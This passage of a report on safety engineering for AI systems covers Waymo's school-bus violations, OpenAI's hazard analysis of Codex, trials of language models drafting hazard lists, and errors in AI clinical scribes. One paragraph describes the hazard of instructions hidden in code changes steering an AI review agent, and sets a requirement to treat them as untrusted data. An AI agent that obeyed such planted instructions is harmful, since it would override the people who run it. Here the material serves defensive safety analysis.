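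Ellis and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to resume after an interruption, but three models still failed every time and the fourth failed in 9 out of 10 trials. They suggest that the software keep a separate record of the questions and advice each call must cover, tick off items as the call proceeds, and check the record before the call ends. They have not tested this, but the insulin chatbot already does something similar when it keeps asking until it has both a weight and a trimester. In SHARD's terms, such a record is a barrier against omission but not against commission or value, because a list of what the agent must say does not limit what else it may say or how wrong that may be.

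## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

A robotaxi, like the two clinical agents, combines open-ended input with a small set of outputs. Almost anything can appear in front of its cameras, from a mattress in the road to a police officer waving traffic through, but the car can only steer, brake and accelerate. The same action can be right in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, the car may pass a parked delivery van but not a school bus that is letting children off.

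American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. An analyst could identify early in an STPA that a car might release its brakes while the stop arm is still out, because one of the method's four kinds of unsafe command is a command that ends too soon. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its cars to stop for school buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped and then drove on, and others seem not to have stopped at all.

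### Nineteen violations in Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The car stopped, drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. It thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

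The school district in Austin, Texas, was already recording illegal passes with cameras it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had committed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*). In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

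Waymo refused, and said in early December that it would instead recall the software, which does not require bringing cars into a garage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that most of the fleet received in mid-September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The report lists 12 citations and no collisions.

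Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, and those five violations do not prove that the fix failed. Old software is a less likely explanation for the later incidents.

### After the fix

In December Waymo took two cars to a school district parking lot and tested them for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

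The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, then opened its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from an office, in this case in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

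Austin had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The NTSB later added a 25 March violation to its inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

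The rate of incidents can fall after the fix even if most incidents happen after it, because the later period is much longer. In Austin the rate did fall, from 1.5 a week in the autumn to a total of five in the eight weeks from 20 November and about one in the eight weeks after that. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. A citation also requires somebody to record the car, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

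Both federal inquiries were still open in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, wrote that he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A car can also hurt someone when everything works as built, for example if low sun hides a pedestrian from its camera. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these cases. It attributes them to insufficiencies in the specification (nobody said what the car should do) or in performance (the car cannot do it well enough). A triggering condition, such as the low sun, is the feature of a scene that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

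The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. For a robotaxi and a school bus, the four groups might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits until the stop arm retracts | The car drives on because its software predicts that it is blocking the bus |
| Unknown | A bus design that nobody tested but the software recognises | A pattern of flashing lights that nobody tested and the software misreads |

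Engineers reduce the number of known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting where and when the car drives, then testing those scenarios again. To find unknown unsafe scenarios, teams vary scenes in simulation, drive on real roads and analyse triggering conditions. Once they find a problem, they can fix it. They can never show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, so they set a target for the remaining risk in advance and collect enough driving data to support it, though a sample can prove only so much.

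ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for components that learn from data. A team cannot write "recognise a school bus" as lines of code, so part of the specification is in the training examples. The team therefore sets safety requirements for the data, such as which bus models, viewing angles and lighting conditions it must include, and analyses what errors gaps in the data could cause. It also has to argue from evidence that the trained model is good enough, monitor the model in use, and re-evaluate it after a change. The December test with seven makes of bus would have been a natural one to run before release.

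The school-bus hazard moves between cells of the table. Stopping for a bus was a known scenario long before 2025, and Waymo presumably had good reason to count it as safe. Waymo reports that the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some encounters with buses then became unsafe without anyone at the company knowing. They became known in October, and the November fix should have made them safe again.

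So the known hazard had a new triggering condition that had not been identified. A table like this one also describes only one version of the software, so Waymo's engineers would have had to fill it in again for the August release. Replaying recorded bus encounters through the new version might have revealed the change, but a replay shows only what the car would do first, because the recorded bus and pedestrians cannot react to it.

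### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's cars already had a rule to stop for school buses, and they often stopped at first. According to Waymo, a second rule then overrode it. This rule was to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, the car would move off to clear the way. The fix prevents the software from ranking this second rule above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

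This is a failure of planning. It resembles the case of the rental cars on the ferry, where an anti-theft device worked as designed, but in the wrong place. Two sensible requirements conflicted, and reviewers who considered each one separately would have approved both. Analysts using STPA might have found the conflict by asking when "move out of the way" would be an unsafe command.

Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation does not match the videos. In many of them the car never visibly stopped or slowed, so it cannot have waited and then proceeded. A stopped school bus also does not move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so a car in front of it is not blocking it. Austin's transport director partly supports this objection. He told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Waymo's count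 is also consistent with the objection, since the company attributed only 12 citations to the planning fault when Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. The two figures may not cover the same events, but other causes probably contributed.

The most obvious possible cause is a failure of perception. The car in the January incident sent a query about whether the bus had active signals, which suggests that its software could not classify them with confidence, even in clear daylight. Waymo's collection of data on light patterns in December also points to a recognition problem. The public documents do not establish the cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks the company how it detects and classifies stopped school buses, and what role remote staff play in deciding whether a car may proceed.

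Besides planning, remote advice is the only cause that the record clearly establishes, at least for 12 January. The remote agent was supposed to be a barrier for when the software was uncertain. The car had already stopped, and the agent's mistake removed that protection. The supervisors of the telephone agent for cataract patients could do similar damage by overriding a correct referral.

Whether remote staff control a vehicle or only advise it matters little if the vehicle acts on a wrong answer. Companies often point out that their staff only advise, and Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, compares its specialists to the dispatchers who help human drivers. A safer design would keep the vehicle still as soon as one agent answers "yes, it is a school bus", but would require a second agent to confirm a "no". If each agent is wrong once in 100 questions and their errors are independent,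 both are wrong once in 10,000. But both would see the same video, so a blurred or badly framed picture could mislead them together.

### Leaving buses out of the design domain

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as particular districts, weather, roads and times of day. Restricting the domain is a preventive barrier. If a car cannot handle snow, the company keeps it in the garage when snow is forecast.

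Koopman argues that, early in the series of incidents, Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operating domain until it could prove that it had solved the problem. He suggests that the company could have avoided the hours when buses run, avoided known routes and stops, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the buses' locations were available.

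The district demanded the simplest version, a ban for 8 hours and 10 minutes of each school day. The ban does well against the conditions for a barrier. It relies on a clock rather than on the car's cameras, its planning software or a remote agent, so none of the suspected causes could defeat it, and an auditor could check compliance from trip records. It would not cover a bus on a midday field trip, however. It would also remove the service at the busiest times, and many of the passengers would travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars are much safer overall, moving those passengers to human drivers would add risk. This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal, although it applies less to narrower options, such as keeping away from scheduled stops.

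The district had little power to insist. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. Waymo paid its tickets on time, and 25 tickets at $300 each come to $7,500.

Some limits on the domain work only if the car can detect them. A company can program time limits and map boundaries in advance, but the car has to recognise a closed lane, a flooded street or a construction zone when it gets there. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

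### When a stopped car is the hazard

A self-driving car that has a fault or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for needs to get to a safe state, which engineers call a minimal-risk condition. Usually the car pulls over or stops where it is. Waymo's cars must do this themselves because they have no driver to take over. When a car is beside a school bus with its stop arm out, stopping is the easy choice because the law already requires it.

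Elsewhere a stop can create a new hazard. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a rear-end collision, and one that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train. On 1 March 2026, after a gunman killed three people in central Austin, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, whose driver had to find another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes. The Texas Tribune reports that emergency officials saw no significant effect on the response and that they had trained for such a case. The training was a mitigating barrier, and it worked because an officer happened to be nearby.

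Many cars can also stop for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars at dark traffic signals waited for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. Stopping is a cautious response for a single car, but dozens of cars waiting for the same small team can block a city's junctions.

Waymo wanted a rule about priority vehicles as a barrier against blocking ambulances, but in autumn 2025 the rule overrode the barrier against passing a school bus. The fix gives the school bus priority, which is surely right when nobody else is waiting. It leaves unresolved the harder case in which a car has stopped for a school bus and an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind.

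### Crash rates

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks for the same cities, and 85 per cent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. During the school-bus dispute, Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which matches the 92 per cent reduction in the 2025 comparison.

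Waymo's staff took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable. But the differences are large, and the insurance claims come from outside the company. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a meaningful comparison needs several hundred million miles.

None of this says much about school buses. The cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release existed, so those miles contain no information about it. Even a current average can hide a serious problem in a rare scene. Suppose that human drivers injure pedestrians at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, and Waymo's cars at 1/12. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that on those miles the cars are 100 times as dangerous as an average human driver. Then the overall rate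 is

0.9999 × 1/12 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.093.

The cars would still look almost 11 times safer than human drivers. These values are invented, but they show how a good average can coexist with a dangerous fault.

Koopman proposes a different test, that in any specific situation a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says the company is confident it is also safer than humans around school buses. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 passes a year, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the district installed the cameras.

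Koopman divides 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get a rate of 12 per cent, and estimates the rate for human drivers at about 1 per cent. This comparison overstates the difference, because a robotaxi works most of the day and meets far more buses than a private car does. If it covers ten times the distance, the gap almost disappears. He also cites a police figure that 98 per cent of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester, as evidence that people learn and Waymo's cars did not. But if only about 1 per cent of drivers get a ticket, most ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. The fall in annual violations is better evidence that tickets change people's behaviour.

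The useful comparison would be between Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets, measured in violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which is part of the data needed for that comparison.

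## Hazard lists for a code generator, and lists drafted by models

A code generator is harder to analyse than a robotaxi because its output is open-ended as well as its input. A generated program might run a shop's website or manage a hospital's records, and the generator's maker usually doesn't know which. OpenAI faced this problem with Codex, a language model it trained further on public code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. Programmers could use Codex through GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

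### Testing Codex before listing its hazards

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI drew up a hazard list for Codex. The team tested what the model could do before asking what could go wrong. A conventional analysis can begin with hazards only because engineers already know what a component such as a valve does and how it fails, and nobody knew this about Codex.

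In the tests, Codex could handle two or three variables that depended on each other but had difficulty with four or more. It wrote single functions well, especially for common exercises, but did poorly at planning programs with several modules. It never produced correct code for processes that run at the same time and must not interfere with each other. The choice of a single word in the request often determined whether the code was correct.

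The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. One hazard was that malicious amateurs could build weapons or aerospace software that had previously required a state's resources. The team rated it catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. That was reasonable at the time, but current models write programs that span many files, so the rating is out of date. A hazard log for such a product needs a date and a model version beside every likelihood.

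### Harms and ratings

Khlaaf and colleagues defined four losses, which they intended for language models in general:

- Direct harm, such as injury, psychological harm, damage to property or the denial of an important service.
- Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation that leads someone to do harm.
- Discriminatory harm to a group of people.
- Consequential error, where false information leads people or institutions to decisions that make someone's life worse.

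They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. The probability levels come from an American military safety standard, and the team chose them by judgement because it had little data. Each combination leads to a decision:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
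| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

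In one published example of insecure code, a programmer whose code already contains a bug asks Copilot to continue it, and Copilot adds further defects that expose the users of the finished product. The team rated this 2B, which is unacceptable. It then listed controls, including security scanners, further training of the model and better documentation, and lowered the rating to 2C, which changes the decision from "stop" to "ask the managers". Khlaaf and colleagues write that the size of each control's effect is still an open question, so the decision to sell the product depends on the team's judgement that the controls justify the lower rating.

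Another example looks like a mistake. For the weapons hazard, limits on the number of requests and on nested functions lower the rating from 1E to 3E. Such limits might make a weapon harder to program, but they would not make the finished weapon less deadly, so they should affect the probability, not the severity.

The main risks on the list go well beyond injury and include biased code (for example, code that assumes there are only two genders), code that looks correct but does something else, unclear liability for copied code, and lost jobs. The team also feared that programmers would trust Codex too much and stop checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".

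Codex only proposed text, and a person had to accept it. Coding agents can also read a company's files, run commands and submit changes, so text from outsiders can influence what they do. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues used language models to run an STPA of an assistant that reviews proposed code changes and can block them. Their analysis included requirements that the assistant treat every change submitted from outside as untrusted data, because it could contain instructions to the assistant, and that nobody be able to switch the underlying model without an audited approval. Neither of the hazards behind these requirements is among the pressing risks that Khlaaf and colleagues published in 2022.

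### One security flaw, three ways to find it

Suppose a programmer asks a code generator for a login page, and the generated code puts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. The page works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type part of a command into the name box and read every customer's record. This attack is called SQL injection.

A team that starts from capabilities, as OpenAI did, would give the model many such requests and count how often it writes the flaw. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues that used GitHub's code scanner to look for vulnerabilities in Copilot's suggestions. This approach can also reveal conditions that make the flaw more likely, such as a bug in the programmer's existing code. But it depends on somebody thinking of security when they design the tests, because the flawed page would pass tests that only check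 whether visitors can log in.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 "AI hazards", meaning root causes of failure rather than sources of harm, the usual sense of "hazard". It sorts them by the stage of development at which they arise, by whether they are technical, social or procedural, and by whether they concern the AI software or the wider application. A project team takes the entries for its current stage, strikes out the irrelevant ones and records its reasons. In a trial on a system that detects faults in power grids, the team struck out the entry for discriminatory data because the system's only inputs were voltage and current.

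Several entries in the catalogue fit the login page. "Choice of untrustworthy data source" and "data poisoning" apply because public code contains the flaw and an attacker could plant more of it. "Inadequate planning of performance requirements" applies if the developers measured only whether code runs. "Concept drift", a change in what counts as the right output for a given input, fits code that was safe until someone discovered a new attack. But the catalogue has no entry for insecure output, so the analyst must already have that harm in mind. Schnitzer and colleagues call the catalogue preliminary and built it around the power-grid classifier, which has no comparable output.

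Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, start from the people and processes around the model. They adapted STPA to AI and tried it on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each case, with teams as well as machines in the boxes, and found three main types of unsafe command:

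- A component malfunctions. For the login page, the security scanner might crash and let the file through.
- Somebody makes a poor decision or misuses the system. A manager might set the scanner's threshold so high that it ignores the flaw.
- Teams fail to coordinate. Security staff might know that the model writes this flaw but never tell the people who choose its training data.

Missing feedback between teams recurred across the three case studies. For a code generator, the most important missing feedback is probably from the companies that suffer break-ins to the model's developers. An analyst would not find this gap through a capability test or the catalogue. But a control diagram cannot show how often the model writes the flaw, and Rismani and colleagues did not compare their results with those of another method.

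For this flaw, the capability test is the most useful place to start, because it finds the dangerous output and shows whether a fix works. The control diagram then helps explain how that output reaches a live website. The catalogue takes little effort to use, so it can serve as a check on both.

### Drafts from chatbots

All of these methods take skilled people a long time, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) reports an early trial with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Diemert and Weber described three water heaters of increasing complexity to the model and asked it 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. They then judged every word of the answers.

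About 64 per cent of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59 per cent contained something wrong. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the valve that lets water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water leaving it. Models are now far better, so the trial is of historical interest. The task was also easier than finding hazards, because the researchers had already chosen what to ask. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied ChatGPT to an automatic brake and an electricity system. They were more optimistic, finding that ChatGPT may be inadequate alone but may outperform human experts if people design the collaboration carefully.

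Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, had a model draft the hazard list for a chatbot that recommends walking trails. GPT-4o helped them identify 20 groups of people with an interest in the product, 145 losses to those groups and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of them, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area or in hazardous conditions.

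Fifty is still several times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and the length seems to have been a drawback. Hong and colleagues developed safeguards for only three of the 50: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They left out the dangerous trails, although a walker who follows a recommendation into a storm could die. They wanted to illustrate the method, so the choice may not reflect their priorities for a real product. But a team with a long list and little time could easily make the same choice by accident. Hong and colleagues also had no expert's list to compare theirs with, so the trial shows that a model can list many hazards with little effort, but not how many important ones it missed.

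In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) at the University of York had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM analyses without human help. FRAM looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive and followed the requested format better. Both chatbots failed to consider the system as a whole or build on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton were more positive about a back-and-forth conversation between analyst and chatbot, although that work was exploratory.

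HAZOP looks better suited to automation because its guidewords break the task into small questions. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for a 2026 safety symposium, describes a trial on a portable system that produces water. The team divided the analysis into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. System experts then reviewed the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. The paper presents the model as an addition to the early stages of a HAZOP, but still advises caution.

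A worksheet drafted by a model can resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2025), four models wrote HAZOP worksheets that scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert reference, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If its share of valid ones was within that range, a reviewer had to find between 6 and 13 valid scenarios in each worksheet. The models also tended to suggest procedural safeguards, which usually rank low in ISO/IEC's order of remedies.

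### Does a draft narrow the analyst's thinking?

A reviewer can delete a wrong row, but a missing row is harder to notice. In Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, the main danger of an AI draft is its effect on the person who reads it. The paper describes four ways in which an analyst who starts from a draft may find less than one who starts from a blank page:

- The draft's categories suggest what counts as a hazard, so the analyst looks for more of the same.
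- Checking the draft takes up the time that the analyst would have spent looking for other hazards.
- An analyst who thinks of something that is not in the draft may doubt it and leave it out.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that the analyst would find alone, and *s* the share of the analyst's ability that survives the four effects. With one reviewer, the expected share found is

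Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h.

Siddique sets *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85, and gives the four effects values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is about 0.10, so Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68. The analyst and the AI together would find 68 per cent of the hazards, whereas the analyst alone would find 85 per cent.

Siddique acknowledges that none of these values was measured in safety work. The largest loss comes from the 0.3, which assumes that an analyst with 30 per cent of the time to explore finds 30 per cent as much. That is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the obvious hazards first. But the conclusion also holds with less extreme values. The combined result falls below the analyst's own 85 per cent whenever *s* is less than about 0.67, and four effects that each remove only 10 per cent bring *s* down to 0.66.

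Some of the other figures need correcting. Siddique states that starting from a draft is safe if the AI finds at least 74 per cent of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84 per cent. The paper also compares the 68 per cent for one reviewer with 88 per cent for three analysts and an AI who work separately and then combine their lists. With equal numbers of people, the formulas give 68 and 84 per cent for one person on each side, and 73 and 88 per cent for three. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 15, which would still be large if the assumptions were right.

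Some evidence supports the general idea. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities, though the task was consulting work rather than hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber had the opposite impression in their own trial. Reading ChatGPT's reasoning often led them to new insights, even when it was wrong, but they did not measure this effect. A direct test would be to give some engineers a draft and others a blank page, then count the hazards each group finds in a system whose accidents are already known.

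Siddique advises the analyst to write a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. This advice is sensible even without that test. The formula gives this order 90 per cent, the best of the four arrangements in the paper, and following it takes little more effort than the usual review.

### STPA on the drafting tool

Tetteh and colleagues treat the drafting tool as a system with hazards of its own, which partly answers Siddique's argument, though they don't discuss it. Their STPA of the tool found, for example, that it might cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, that a tampered description could steer the analysis, and that somebody might email a report before fixing its errors.

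The resulting tool leaves less to the model. Once the model has listed the controllers and their commands, ordinary software creates a blank entry for each of STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague requirements and overconfident claims. If any check fails, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

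The team also wrote 21 rules for the model's prompt, such as a ban on inventing standards. It tested them with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and graded each answer from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The effect is large, but the team wrote both the rules and the grading scheme. The grades also reflect how carefully the model wrote, which may have little to do with how many real hazards it found. No human experts did the same task for comparison.

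The blank entries protect against omissions only for controllers the model has listed. If the model omits the night-shift technician, the software creates no entries for the technician's commands, and the table still looks complete. One of the 21 rules requires the model to name areas where it may have missed something and to invite the engineer to add to them. This rule comes closest to answering Siddique, but nobody has tested whether engineers who receive the invitation find more.

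The length of the list also depends heavily on the model. For three pieces of hardware, including a medical pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system and GPT-4o listed 45, under the same rules. The longer list may contain more repetition, so the counts alone don't show which analysis was better. But an engineer who saw only GPT-4o's list couldn't tell from it that another model would produce four times as many commands.

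### Estimating what everyone missed

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, because that would require a second list of everything that could go wrong, and no such list exists. Some failures become known only through accidents, years after the designers made their choices. A method can ensure that the analyst considers every box on a diagram, but the diagram may still leave something out.

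Two independent lists do give some information about what is missing. Suppose Ana finds 30 hazards, Ben finds 20, and 12 of them are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38. Ben found 12 of Ana's 30, or 40 per cent. If he also found 40 per cent of all the hazards there are, his 20 must be 40 per cent of the total, which is therefore 50:

N ≈ (30 × 20) / 12 = 50.

About 12 hazards are then on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

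The estimate assumes that a hazard on Ana's list is no more likely than any other to be on Ben's. In practice some hazards are obvious and others obscure. Both analysts tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a product has 100 hazards. Each analyst has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of 50 obvious ones, and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones. On average, each list has 45 hazards and the overlap is 32.5, so the formula gives a total of about 62. The analysts would conclude that they had missed about 5 hazards, when they had missed more than 40.

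Shared blind spots are the extreme case. If Ana and Ben trained at the same company and neither ever thinks about attackers, the estimate stays at 50 however many security hazards there are, because those hazards don't affect any of the three numbers. Two language models trained on much the same text are likely to have this problem too. If instead Ana knows about security and Ben about medicine, their lists will overlap very little, and the formula will give too high a total.

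Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models, counting shared words missed many matches that comparing meanings found. The difference was 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. If a program recognised only 6 of Ana and Ben's 12 shared hazards, the estimated total would double to 100.

The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning to keep looking when it is high and somebody has checked the matches. A low estimate is weak evidence that the list is complete. The estimate is meaningless if one analyst has read the other's list. Suppose an AI drafts 30 hazards, and a reviewer accepts them all and adds 2. The formula gives (30 × 32) / 30 = 32, the number already found, so the list appears complete no matter how many hazards both of them missed. A team that wants to use the estimate needs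 the analyst to finish a separate list before reading the AI's draft.

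## AI-written consultation notes checked by clinicians

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. The main barrier between a scribe's mistake and the patient is the clinician who reads the draft and approves it. Health services rely on the fact that she was at the consultation and knows what the patient told her. This makes the note easier to check than an AI-drafted hazard list, where an engineer has to think of whatever the draft leaves out.

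### How a scribe writes a note

The AI scribe records the conversation, and speech recognition transcribes it, sometimes labelling each speaker. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician corrects and approves the draft, and it enters the patient's record, where other clinicians will rely on it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also describes functions such as drafting letters and suggesting clinical codes.

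An AI scribe is about as open-ended as the Meal-bot was at launch, because a patient can say anything and the note is free text. But the note has to match the consultation, and any mismatch that matters is a failure. A recipe has no single correct version, so FMEA suits a scribe better than it suited the Meal-bot's bleach recipe.

### A short FMEA

For each failure in an FMEA, the analyst records the effect, the likely causes and the existing controls. She then rates its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it in time, and multiplies the three ratings into a "risk priority number". The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first and rates them again after each change.

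*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides five-level scales for the first two ratings. Severity runs from minor (such as inconvenience to one patient) to catastrophic (such as several deaths). Likelihood runs from very low (under 1 per cent) through medium (10 to 60 per cent) to very high (over 90 per cent). The table below numbers these levels from 1 to 5 and adds a detection scale, on which 5 means the clinician would almost never notice the error. All the ratings are illustrative.

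| Failure | Example | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The note of a telephone call describes an examination of a rash | A later doctor relies on an examination that never happened | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Omitted symptom | The patient mentions blood in her stool and the note doesn't | Late diagnosis | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Wrong negation | The patient reports inflamed knees and the note records no swelling | Wrong diagnosis or no treatment | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
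| Wrong speaker | A husband mentions his own penicillin allergy and the note gives it to his wife | She gets a second-choice antibiotic | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong drug or dose | The patient takes ibuprofen and the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug | The next doctor prescribes from a false list | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the rash, knee and nifedipine errors in commercial products. The other two examples are invented.

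The products are less informative than they look because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. Raising likelihood from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, even if the error has gone from 5 per cent of notes to 50. Multiplying the ratings can also rank a trivial failure above a dangerous one. A clumsy phrase that appears in every note and that doctors rarely notice would score 1 × 5 × 4 = 20, while the wrong drug scores 16.

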